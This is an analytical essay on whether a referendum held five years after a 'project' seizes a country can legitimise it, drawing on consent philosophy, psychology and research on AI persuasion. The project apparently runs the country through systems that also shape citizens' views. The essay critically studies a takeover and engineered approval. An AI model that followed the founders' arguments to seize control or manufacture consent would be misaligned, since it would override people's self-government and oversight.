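*The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, by Elkins and Hudson, covers 644 national referendums on constitutional matters held up to 2016. Voters approved 168 of 179 new constitutions (94 per cent) but only 277 of 451 amendments (61 per cent). New constitutions won 84 per cent of the vote on average, and amendments won 73 per cent. The project's 93 per cent is above both averages but not remarkable.

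Elkins and Hudson offer several explanations. Leaders who can choose whether to hold a vote tend to hold one when they expect to win. Even when the old constitution required a referendum for amendments, only half of the 68 replacements went to a vote. Countries that replace their constitutions are also less democratic on average, and some of their official counts are suspect. Voters may have no real opinion of a document of ten or twenty thousand words, and people without an opinion tend to say yes. Or they may see both the failed old order and the untried new one as bad choices, and gamble on the new one.

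This last explanation is the most relevant here because it concerns the fallback. Elkins and Hudson did not test it directly. They found that amendments were markedly less likely to pass in more democratic countries, but they found no clear effect for new constitutions, too few of which were defeated to learn much from.

In five of those eleven defeats, the government was more or less obliged to hold the vote, as Kenya's was in 2005 after a court ruling. In four others (Uruguay in 1980, the Seychelles in 1992, Albania in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2000), regimes or ambitious leaders chose to hold a vote and misjudged the result. So authoritarian rule does not guarantee a yes. But these countries still had working states after the defeats. France rejected a constitution in May 1946 and approved a different one in October. Kenya kept its old constitution. Uruguay's generals stayed in power and introduced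 some of their rejected changes anyway, so voters at least lost nothing by voting no.

Chile is the closest historical parallel to version A. General Augusto Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973. His 1980 constitution provided for a vote on whether he should continue, with open elections to follow if he lost. He held the vote in 1988, lost it, and left the presidency. Chileans could still replace him fifteen years after the coup because the country ran on ordinary officials, teachers and engineers, who knew how to do their jobs whoever was in government. If Pinochet had won 93 per cent under those conditions, the result would have been impressive.

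### Is there a good reason to hold the vote?

The political theorist Jeffrey Lenowitz doubts that constitution-makers have a good general reason to hold ratification votes, even where rejection is easy. In *A Trust That Cannot Be Delegated* (Lenowitz, 2015), he defines a ratification referendum as one in which the framers submit a constitution to the people for binding approval before it takes effect. The project's referendum would not meet this definition, since the order has been in force for five years. His later objections still apply to it, because they concern what voters can judge.

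People often defend ratification by appealing to *constituent power*, the people's power to make and unmake their own constitution. In a later article, *The People Cannot Choose a Constitution*, Lenowitz argues that this defence works only if voters can make a "meaningful choice", which means understanding what the constitution would do, comparing it with their own values and interests, and voting accordingly. Constitutions are long and technical, most people have little time to study them, and voters rarely get a second attempt. According to New Books Network's *Jeffrey A. Lenowitz, "Constitutional Ratification Without Reason"* (2022), Lenowitz also rejects two other defences in his book, that ratification makes constitution-making more representative and that it helps make the result legitimate. He concludes that no justification holds in all circumstances, so a particular country could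 still have a good reason to use ratification.

Richman's *Review of "The People Cannot Choose a Constitution"* objects that Lenowitz shifts from asking about the people to asking about each voter. Voters might choose well together even if most of them know very little. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

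Richman illustrates this by comparing 55 experts, each right 95 per cent of the time, with 1,000,001 ordinary voters, each right 50.5 per cent of the time. The experts' majority is wrong about 4 times in 10^22, and the ordinary voters' majority is wrong about one-fiftieth as often.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on both conditions. If each voter were right 49.5 per cent of the time, the majority would be almost certain to get the answer wrong. If all of them took their opinion from the same newspaper, a million voters would be no more reliable than the newspaper. Elkins and Hudson's suggestion that uninformed voters lean towards yes is a problem for Richman, because a general lean of that kind would make voters worse than chance whenever the right answer was no. The evidence from Oregon is also a problem, because voters' mistakes about state aid mostly pointed in the same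 direction and could not cancel out. Richman's reply shows that ignorance does not necessarily defeat ratification, but it doesn't show that voters in real referendums meet the theorem's conditions.

Neither argument works in quite the same way when the fallback is gone. For Richman, the right answer is the one that fully informed voters would give when comparing the constitution with what they would have otherwise. In version B, the alternative is collapse. Nearly every voter can make that comparison correctly without pooling judgments with a million others. The majority's verdict, however reliable, is that the project is better than collapse, which was clear without a referendum.

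Many independent judgements could help with one harder question, whether a "no" would really bring collapse. Nurses, farmers and engineers each know something about how their own part of the country would cope. But Richman's theorem would apply only if they drew on that knowledge rather than relying on the project's forecast.

Lenowitz's worry about ignorance is less serious in the test case than in an ordinary ratification. After five years, people know how the project taxes them, how its police behave and what happens to those who complain, which is more than any American could have known about the Constitution in 1787. But in version B, a voter who has thought hard about the order and found it unjust has the same reason to vote yes as one who has never thought about it. Lenowitz requires voters to be able to act on their evaluation as well as make one, and without a fallback they can't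 act on it.

The longer a vote is delayed, the more people learn about the new order, but the less able they may be to do without it. By 1975, British voters had seen enough of the European Community to form an opinion of it, and Britain could still leave. The project would have done better to hold its vote while its own citizens were in that position, or to keep the old constitution usable until they had voted.

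## Can approval given afterwards justify what was done before?

Even if a vote showed exactly what people thought of the project, it would come five years after the takeover. Their approval could clearly affect what the project may do in the sixth year, but it is harder to see how it could justify what the project did on the first day, when nobody had agreed to anything. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using examples about parents, doctors and careless pedestrians.

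### The parent's wager

In his 1972 article *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents who restrict a child for her own good as wagering that she will later see the wisdom of it. He called this later agreement "future-oriented consent". He said little more about the idea and applied it only to parents.

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based a general theory on actual consent. She argued that interfering with people for their own good is justified if they consent beforehand or afterwards, or would consent if someone asked them or told them a relevant fact. Her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), adds that consent does not count if it was obtained by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it depends on missing information or faulty logic.

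A well-meaning project could appeal to Carter's theory by claiming that it took over for the country's good and that 93 per cent of voters now agree. It might not need the referendum, because people who would say yes if asked are already disposed to consent. The theory would not help a project whose leaders simply wanted power, since Carter defends only people who interfere for the other person's good.

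Her critics denied that approval given afterwards is consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, sets out the case made by Joel Feinberg, Tziporah Kasachkoff and others. Kasachkoff gives the example of a theft, which the owner's later approval cannot turn into a loan. Feinberg thought that what looks like later consent is closer to forgiveness. Gunderson adds that a right to refuse protects people because others have to ask first, and that it would protect them much less if others could act and then wait to see whether they objected.

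In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak argues that later consent isn't necessary. A father makes four-year-old Billy finish his vegetables before he gets ice cream. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to judge the rule, the father was still right to impose it. Husak thinks the father's justification depends on whether the rule was reasonable at the time, and that Billy's later opinion is irrelevant even if his father could predict it.

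### Giving up a claim

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, defends an idea that he says other philosophers considered dead. He argues that each objection to subsequent consent applies equally to consent given beforehand. Since everyone agrees that prior consent can make an act permissible, an objection that would rule out both must be mistaken.

He first separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws a man's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The man can later be glad it happened and still demand money for his soaked belongings. Husak agrees that gratitude is not consent. If a man's wife leaves him and he later marries someone he loves more, he may think his first wife did him a favour, but she could not tell the divorce court that he had consented.

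Chwang thinks that consenting to something afterwards requires only not minding it. In his view, a person who does not mind gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation, even if she would have preferred that it had never happened. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's article and only then asked for permission. Chwang did not want it cited, but he did not mind, and told the student so. He thinks prior consent also requires only not minding, since people often agree beforehand to things they do not want.

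Not minding something requires some thought about it. Chwang notes that not minding is different from having no attitude at all, so citizens who have never considered the takeover have not consented to it.

On Chwang's account, voters in the referendum were asked the wrong question. Someone may vote yes because life is better under the project and still want its founders to stand trial. Someone else may vote no because she wants the old constitution back, yet be willing to drop every complaint against the founders. The account implies that the second voter has consented to the takeover and the first has not.

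### Can later consent change an earlier act?

Consent seems by definition to concern the present or the future. In *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Donald Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" (quoted by Chwang) how later consent could remove a right that the person still had at the time. Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about deciding afterwards not to demand compensation. He also compares later consent to a bank loan, which a customer can get today because he will repay it later.

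The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bank acted on what it expected, and a customer who never repays still got his loan. A note by Chwang allows for this reading. His main reply, that people can give up a claim after the event, is better and plainly true.

But his critics can accept this and still deny that the act becomes permissible. Suppose the woman whose builder mended her roof without asking decides that she does not mind and drops any complaint. She has released the builder from whatever he owed her, but that does not show that he never owed her anything.

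Some everyday cases support Chwang. If a friend borrows a bicycle without asking and the owner does not mind, most people would say the friend did nothing wrong. However, the friend probably knew that the owner was easy-going, so the owner's attitude at the time explains the permission as well as anything she said later. A stranger who took the bicycle hoping the owner would not mind seems to have done wrong even if she does not.

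Different areas of law treat later approval differently. According to the legal scholar Witmer-Rich, criminal law totally rejects consent given after the event. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, accepts it and calls it ratification. If an agent buys a house for a client without authority, the client can ratify the purchase, and the contract then counts as authorised from the start.

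The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets limits on ratification, though. The client must know the important facts. The agent cannot rely on a ratification obtained by deceit or improper pressure. And a client who ratifies to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible. This last rule fits version B closely. Voters who approved the project to avoid collapse could be bound by its arrangements with other countries, for example, but could still hold the founders responsible for the takeover.

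To justify an act, later approval must also outweigh any refusal at the time. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty imagines a friend, Alfred, who has long wanted a pierced ear but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment and says no. Alfred always loses his nerve and then recovers it, so everyone knows he will say afterwards that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty concludes that, outside binding contracts, a considered refusal at the time of the act outweighs consent given earlier or later. He takes no position on whether later consent is possible at all.

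Chwang considered a version of this problem, the objection that his view would permit rape if the victim later approved. He replied that sex needs special rules, under which refusal at the time often outweighs consent at another time. The case of Alfred's ear suggests that the rule covers more than sex. If it also covers government, later approval could not justify the takeover to anyone who opposed it in the first year, even those who had changed their minds by the fifth.

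### When consent never comes

Someone who acts in the hope of later consent may never get it, because the other person may die first. Van De Veer objected that the rightness of the act would then depend on luck. Chwang replies that we can judge an act either by how it turns out or by what the agent had good reason to expect. If we judge by outcomes, prior consent depends on luck too, because a surgeon might unknowingly rely on a forged consent form. If we judge by reasonable expectations, neither the surgeon nor the person who counted on later consent is at fault. Chwang says critics go wrong by judging prior consent by expectations and later consent by outcomes.

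Chwang illustrates this with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and a passer-by who has no time to warn him pulls him back. The passer-by can be almost certain that the man will not mind once he learns the bridge is unsafe.

The reply works for the bridge but raises a problem for the project. If reasonable expectations determine whether an act was right, the takeover was right or wrong on the day it happened, and the referendum five years later could only be evidence of what the project had reason to expect. If outcomes determine it, the referendum matters, but so does everyone who refused or died in the meantime.

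The project also could not have expected everybody to consent, whereas the passer-by could expect one man to. In a country with ten million voters, a 93 per cent yes leaves 700,000 people who said no. Even optimistic founders must have known that many people would refuse.

### Approval with the wrong causes

A scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what he did to them has not obtained their consent. Chwang agrees, and treats some of these cases as ordinary changes of mind. A patient can also change her mind several times before an operation, so anyone who believes in consent needs a way to decide which of a person's opinions counts. Any good method would count the opinion a person held before being brainwashed.

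This does not work for a child raised in a cult, who had no earlier opinion. For such cases, Chwang says that consent must have the right sort of cause. Brainwashing doesn't qualify because it bypasses a person's reasoning. He accepts ordinary upbringing, although parents also instil the values by which their children later judge them. He does not say what separates the two, and admits that he leaves the matter "nebulous".

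Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) offers a partial answer while discussing John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who gives a patient a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs, after which she approves of the treatment. Rawls thought her approval irrelevant, but Howard thinks he dismissed it too quickly, since every value a person holds has some cause. On Howard's view, her approval justifies nothing if the treatment simply implanted it, but it may carry some weight if she developed new values over time and can now defend them independently. The Blog of the APA's *consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) suggests that consent is less effective if it rests on preferences that people formed because their society kept them badly informed.

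The man on the bridge judges his rescue with a mind his rescuer had no part in shaping. Most voters in year five also formed their values under the old constitution, so in principle one could compare what they think now with what they thought before. This becomes impossible as the years pass and more voters have known only the project.

### A claim that no court can hear

Chwang writes about individuals, not governments, so applying his account to the test case takes an inference he does not make. If consenting afterwards means giving up a claim, there has to be a claim to give up. Suppose a woman lost her business in the takeover. If her country had independent courts, she could sue the founders, and deciding not to would spare them a lawsuit they had reason to fear. In version B, the courts cannot work without the project's systems, and no other body could make the project pay. By not suing,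 she therefore gives up nothing and spares the founders nothing.

The best reply is that moral claims do not depend on courts. A man who forgives a burglar the police will never catch still gives up something real, because he no longer holds the burglary against him. Claims can also outlast the powers that block them. In 1978 Pinochet's government granted an amnesty for crimes committed since the coup in Chile, and the victims could do little about it. Twenty years later British police arrested Pinochet in London on a Spanish warrant, and Chilean courts went on to convict many of his officers. People who give up a claim against the project in year five might have been able to use it in year thirty.

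The reply shows that people in version B could give up their claims, but it does not help anyone find out whether they have. In Chwang's account, people show that they do not mind by giving up their right to compensation. Where nobody can get compensation, those who do not mind and those who are furious behave in the same way. A project could ask voters separately whether its founders should stand trial, but the answer would mean little unless some court could act on it.

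Another difficulty is that a majority can't forgive on behalf of people who have not forgiven or who are dead, though it can decide not to spend public money on trials. Uruguay's voters declined in 1989, and again in 2009, to overturn a law that protected officers of the former dictatorship from prosecution. In 1989 many of them feared how the army would react to trials. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Gelman v Uruguay* (2011) that this popular support did not release the state from its duties to the victims.

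### "They will be glad we did it"

Founders might argue only that people will be glad in the end, without claiming that anyone consented. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the first-person form of this argument, which often works well. In her example, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work.

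But a fourteen-year-old girl deciding whether to have a baby could reason in the same way. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad it exists. Harman thinks the girl should still wait until she is older. Harman also thinks the girl's later gladness would be reasonable, so the mistake must be inferring from it that the girl should have the baby now.

Harman traces this step to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that a person should prefer something now if she has good reason to believe that she will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

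A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If someone knows that she will later believe something on better evidence, she has reason to believe it already, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. Harman argues that reasonable preferences do not always aim at what is best. They can also depend on whom we love, which changes over time. At twenty, the mother has a reason to be glad of her choice that she did not have at fourteen, when there was no child to love. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and been glad of that one too.

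In Harman's form, the founders' argument would run:

1. If we take over, people will later be glad that we did, and their gladness will be reasonable and well informed.
2. Whatever people will later be glad of in this way, they should prefer now.
3. So people should now prefer that we take over.
4. So we should take over.

The first step could be true. After five years, people under the project have married, had children, changed jobs and moved. A woman who met her husband while queuing for the project's new identity papers may be unable to wish that the takeover had never happened. But the day before the takeover she had not met him, so she did not yet have this reason to prefer it, and the second step fails. If the old constitution had survived, she would probably have been glad of her life under it too.

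The last step is faulty because the founders are deciding for other people, whereas in Harman's own cases the person who decides is also the one who will be glad. Even if people ought to want something, it doesn't follow that anybody else may impose it. For example, a neighbour may not confiscate a smoker's cigarettes, even if the smoker should perhaps prefer to stop.

Showing that people are much happier with the project than they would have been with the old order would not help the founders either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If Mary has the child anyway, she will be more intensely glad of it than she would ever have been of deciding against it, but she still should not have had it.

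Gladness can still be evidence about an earlier choice. In the example of the paper, Harman will be glad because working was the better choice. If people are glad of the project because fewer infants die, their gladness indicates that the takeover did some good, but it would not show that the founders had a right to take over.

### Objections to Harman

Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that she had shown her principle to fail only where love is involved. A founder could add that being glad of honest courts has nothing to do with love. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a restricted version of it. The founder could still try to supply one, but another of her examples suggests that the problem goes beyond love. A lazy man who dislikes authority knows that the army reserves would make him tough and respectful, and that he would then value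 those traits. Harman thinks this gives him no good reason to join, even though his choice doesn't involve love for anyone. A new political order might change people's characters in a similar way.

Howard objects that gladness shows little by itself, even when less is at stake. Someone who spends an evening writing will be glad of it, but she would have been equally glad of an evening with an old friend. Howard also considers cases where one person decides for another, which are closer to the founders' case. One example is the writer A. J. Liebling's story of an old circus clown from the Fratellini family, whose father broke the boy's legs so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard argues that the father could not have relied on this gladness, because he had removed most of his son's other options and could not tell approval from making the best of things.

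Under Howard's replacement test, a prediction that the other person will reasonably be glad of an act can help to justify it if he would also reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman considered a similar principle for a person's own choices and left open whether it is true.

An ordinary founder would probably fail this test. If the project had never taken over, people would have gone on living under the old constitution, and few would have regretted that. A founder who stopped the old government from releasing a deadly pathogen would be more likely to pass, since the survivors of an epidemic would regret that nobody had stepped in. But Howard applies the test to parents, who already have authority to decide for their children. The test may show that a choice was acceptable for someone entitled to make it, but the project was not entitled to make this one.

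### People who would not otherwise exist

Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who conceive a month later have a different child. A takeover changes who meets whom and when. Within a few years, many of the children born would not have existed without it, and after a century or so this would be true of nearly everyone. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. If a choice leads to bad conditions for people who would not otherwise have existed, and their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say whom the choice has harmed. Parfit thought that such a choice could still be wrong.

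Everyone who votes in year five was born before the takeover, so none of them owe their existence to it. The first voters who do will come of age about nineteen years after it. A patient founder could therefore wait for an electorate that has no complaint about being made worse off and cannot easily wish the founding undone, since its members would not exist without it.

In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that people who wholeheartedly affirm their lives, or the people they love, are also committed to affirming whatever these depended on, including things they know to be terrible. A young mother, for example, cannot regret her decision to have her child, all things considered, because the child's existence depended on it. Wallace does not think this justifies her decision, since someone can be unable to regret an act and still recognise that it was wrong.

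Affirmation may not commit people to so much. As Harman notes, a mother can love her daughter and still wish the daughter had never been through a terrible ordeal, even if it helped to form her. Similarly, people may be glad to exist but wish that it had not taken a crime to bring their parents together. Even if Wallace is right, his view does little to justify what the founders did. Most Europeans born since 1945 would not exist without the Second World War, and hardly anyone thinks that this excuses the people who started it.

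Later generations' gladness would also be the wrong kind of attitude for Chwang's purposes. The takeover wronged people alive at the time, and their grandchildren can't give up a claim that wasn't theirs. Gunderson goes further and argues that it makes no sense to speak of people who are not yet born consenting to what others do now. Later generations may have their own complaints about how the project governs them, and they can press these and want its rule to end while still being glad of the events that led to their birth.

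### The takeover and the years after it

A vote in year five on how the project governs from year six onwards comes before the acts it concerns. It is therefore not subsequent consent, and none of Van De Veer's or Kasachkoff's objections apply to it. Its effect on those acts depends only on the conditions that any consent has to meet, including whether the voters could have refused.

If approval works the same way as disapproval, it more plausibly has this forward effect than a backward one. Suppose the man on Mill's bridge is angry with his rescuer. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, his anger does not make the rescue wrong, as long as nobody knew beforehand that he would object, but it does make any further interference wrong. The International Law Commission likewise thought that a state's later acceptance of a coerced treaty takes effect only from the time of acceptance.

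Later approval can change what the founders owe to the people who give it. If a citizen knows what happened, does not mind, and could have pressed her claim for compensation, she has released the founders from it. She can't release them from what they owe to anyone else, or retroactively give them the authority they lacked on the day of the takeover. Madison claimed that ratifying the Constitution could do more than this.

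People may have a practical reason to want later approval to have a stronger retroactive effect, because five years of marriages, house sales and court judgments were made under the project's laws. But they can keep these without approving the takeover. After the American Civil War, for example, the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that although the Confederate government of Texas had been unlawful, its acts necessary for peace and good order, such as those protecting marriage and property, were generally valid.

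## Does approval count when the order has shaped the people who give it?

In version C of the test case, voters get most of their news and advice from the systems they are voting on. Suppose they know all about the takeover, fear no punishment and sincerely want the project to continue. They are approving its future rule, so the objections to consent after the event do not apply. Their approval may still be worth little if the project has spent five years shaping what they think.

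### Williams's principle and its critics

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state must justify its power to everyone it claims authority over. Sparta's officials declared war on the Helots, the people Sparta held in servitude, so Williams thought Helot revolts were simply an enemy's attempts to fight back. A state that tells people they would be wrong to resist claims more than an enemy does, and it must give them a reason other than its own strength.

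A state can drill people into accepting its justification for its power, so their acceptance is not enough by itself. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, adopts what he calls the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the ..." being justified. He thought the principle sound but hard to apply, since somebody has to decide when power has "produced" a belief.

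His earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) describes a simple case. People believe their society is just because their instructors told them so, and they trust the instructors because they believe the society is just. If they then realise that somebody's power is the only reason they hold the belief, they have no reason to keep it.

Because of the word "only," the approval of many voters in version C can still count. A woman whose mother got a hip operation within a week has a reason to approve of the project that did not come from its news service. But if the systems are her only source for how long her mother would have waited under the old constitution, the project has supplied part of her reason.

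Williams meant the principle to expose subtle coercion. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that it detects circular reasoning instead, and that people can reason in a circle without anyone dominating them. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. Everyone else, the insiders, comes to identify with the ruler, and their group loyalty leads them to accept her justification for ruling. Her power has produced their acceptance, so by Williams's principle it does not count. Yet she has used that power against the outsiders, not the insiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who grows careless about her safety after the police arrest an attacker. The arrest has made her beliefs less accurate, but the police have not coerced her.

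Aytac would add that acceptance fails only if power alone created it and the rulers exercise that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. He thinks a state exercises power indirectly when it censors other media and then uses its advantage in information to manipulate people. The votes in version C would fail this test if the project had censored its rivals. If the rivals went out of business because the project's systems were better, the answer is less clear.

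Aytac's revision makes sense for judging whether a ruler dominates a particular citizen. It helps less with a referendum, where the insiders' votes also bind the outsiders. Aytac himself thinks an order that only the insiders have reason to accept would be only partly legitimate.

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene think Williams was not entitled to the principle. Their argument, which Rossi (2024) sets out in *Critical Responsiveness*, follows Weber in holding that a legitimate ruler may help create belief in his own authority. Williams wanted a standard that came from politics itself rather than morality. He could object that using power to influence beliefs is wrong, but that is a moral claim, or he could define political rule to exclude it, but that would be circular.

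Rossi replies that if a state distorts what people know, they cannot tell whether it has given them order and safety or is successfully waging war on some of them. He thinks that, for this reason, a large part of the population may have mistaken apartheid for ordinary government. He objects that people's judgment of such a state is unreliable, as a referee's report would be if the paper's own author had written it. The author may be the paper's best critic, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on that report.

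Version C resembles this, since the systems under review supply most of the evidence. However, an editor who discovers who wrote the report discards it without concluding that the paper is bad. Rossi likewise says that discrediting the story people believe about an institution does not discredit the institution. If he is right, the 93 per cent is not evidence for or against the project.

### Upbringing or manipulation?

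Every government educates its citizens, and much of what they believe about their government comes from school. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, points out that schools also make children learn Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Nobody thinks this invalidates their acceptance of it.

School influences political opinion. Chinese provinces introduced a new high school politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues used this difference in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017) to compare about two thousand students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new textbooks trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. Children in democracies also learn in class that their constitution is a good one, so a principle that discounts everything a state teaches would discount their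 approval too.

We could try to separate upbringing from manipulation by asking whether people would accept the order if it had not influenced them. Newey doubts that this question has a definite answer. If the state indoctrinated a man as a child, we can imagine some histories without the indoctrination in which he rejects the state and others in which he accepts it. Newey suspects that people will choose whichever history suits their politics.

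*Political realism as ideology critique* (Prinz and Rossi, 2017) explains that Williams's own approach is to ask whether people would keep their beliefs once they realised how they came to hold them. Belief in Boyle's law would easily pass this test. The test is also practical, because somebody can tell people where their beliefs came from and see whether they keep them. But people have to reflect with minds that the order helped to form, and in version C they may ask the project's systems to help them think it over.

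Rossi looks at how unequal power is. He is most suspicious of what a very powerful group teaches about its own position, such as praise of family values in a patriarchal society. He accepts that this casts doubt on many familiar institutions, from states to families. By this measure, approval of the project would look very doubtful, since the project controls the country's food, hospitals and most of its news, but approval of any government would look somewhat doubtful.

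Williams also asked whether the pupils had any independent way to assess their instructors. This may be the most useful question to ask about a referendum, because answering it doesn't require tracing the history of each voter's opinions. A pupil can check Boyle's law with a syringe and a pressure gauge. If her country has a free press and an opposition party, she can also check what her teacher says about the government. In version C, she would mostly be checking the project's claims against the project's own systems.

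### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable as his model for *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting, without noticing, to what they can get. He distinguishes these from preferences that people change by deliberately training themselves to want less, or by trying a new way of life and learning from it.

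Elster suggested that adaptation differs from learning in that it reverses when the lost options return. Suppose a woman in version B has stopped caring about elections. If she would care again as soon as elections became possible, she had only adapted. Suppose another woman has watched the project's courts and come to prefer good judges to elected politicians. If she would still prefer them with the old constitution available, she has changed her mind. But nobody in version B can bring back the old options to find out which has happened.

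Reversing an order would also leave some of its effects on people in place, because a regime can form preferences that outlast it. After 1990, East Germans had the same political options as West Germans, but Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear.

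David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, doubts that adaptation by itself spoils consent. It may be irrational to want something less because it is out of reach, but people often consent for poor reasons and their consent still stands. Enoch thinks the preference must be autonomous, which depends on whether injustice shaped it. A climber who loses a leg in an avalanche and comes to prefer chess can validly agree to join a chess club. If people want the project's rule because an unlawful takeover left them no alternative, their consent is suspect, even if they adjusted in the same way as the climber.

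On this view, the origin of the dependence matters again. If the old state had collapsed on its own, people who came to like the project would resemble the climber. But Enoch's account cannot settle whether the takeover was unjust, because a supporter who thinks the founders were right to act will see nothing wrong with the preferences that resulted.

### When people believe that a change is certain

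Psychologists have long known that people may talk themselves into liking restrictions they live under, or may resent them and value a freedom more when somebody takes it away. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain liked the idea more (a standardised coefficient of 0.26), and those who thought it only likely liked it less (−0.18, just short of the usual threshold for statistical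 significance). Among frequent drivers, the figures were 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

In the second experiment, 258 American adults answered questions about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. People who read that the ban would definitely come to the United States said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still vote it down, even if the chance was small, said it mattered more. The effects disappeared when the ban was in India, which makes it less likely that people simply took certainty as a sign that the ban was a good idea.

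The second experiment replicated the main result of the first, but the same researchers ran both, with only about 25 to 32 people in each group. A speed limit is also a minor restriction compared with a new government. Laurin and colleagues say that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages.

Some evidence comes from larger political changes. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, surveyed 288 people before the American presidential election of 2000 and found that they rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied three real changes as they took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first inauguration. She preregistered one of the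 studies. For the inauguration, she surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, again just before Trump took office, and again in the three days afterwards. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, nearly twice as many people became more positive about him as became more negative. The shift appeared even among people who said that they had learned nothing new and who disliked his performance that day.

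That figure shows the direction of the change, not its size. Trump's approval rating never reached 50 per cent in Gallup's polls during that term, so becoming president did not make him popular with most of his opponents. The effect also varies by issue. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

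Choices people make for themselves can work in a similar way. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, let photography students choose which of their prints to keep, and allowed only some of them to change their minds later. The students expected this to make no difference, but those who could change their minds liked their prints less. In a further study, most people still wanted the chance to change their minds. A founder who made the order irreversible might therefore make people more content, though few of them would have chosen to give up the chance to reverse it.

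These results suggest that approval may be inflated in a vote held after rejection has become infeasible, even if everybody answers honestly. A secret ballot would not correct this, because voters who think there is no way back may sincerely like the order better for that reason. If the result is open, as in version A, some voters may judge the project more harshly than they would have without a vote, so a 93 per cent yes there may understate its support. A founder who wanted a high score would have a reason to convince people beforehand that its rule was permanent.

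Such approval could also disappear quickly. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, suggested that people rationalise a regime while it seems permanent and may turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall.

Voters' approval also depends on what they pay attention to. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people viewed a restrictive policy favourably when nobody drew their attention to the restriction or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it. In version C, the project's systems can influence both conditions. The experiments are too small and their topics too trivial to show how much approval this would add after five years, but it would probably add some.

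### How far AI systems can change opinions

AI systems can also argue for the project directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and giving it better instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, or about 26 among people who initially disagreed. When the researchers questioned people again a month after they had talked to one of the models, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

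The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested models that argued for one side before real elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about ten points.

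Researchers disagree about how much personal information helps a model persuade someone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little. But in debates with 900 people, Salvi and colleagues (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) found that the model did better than human opponents only when it had basic personal information, such as age and political leaning. With that information, it was the more persuasive side in 64 per cent of the debates that were not a tie.

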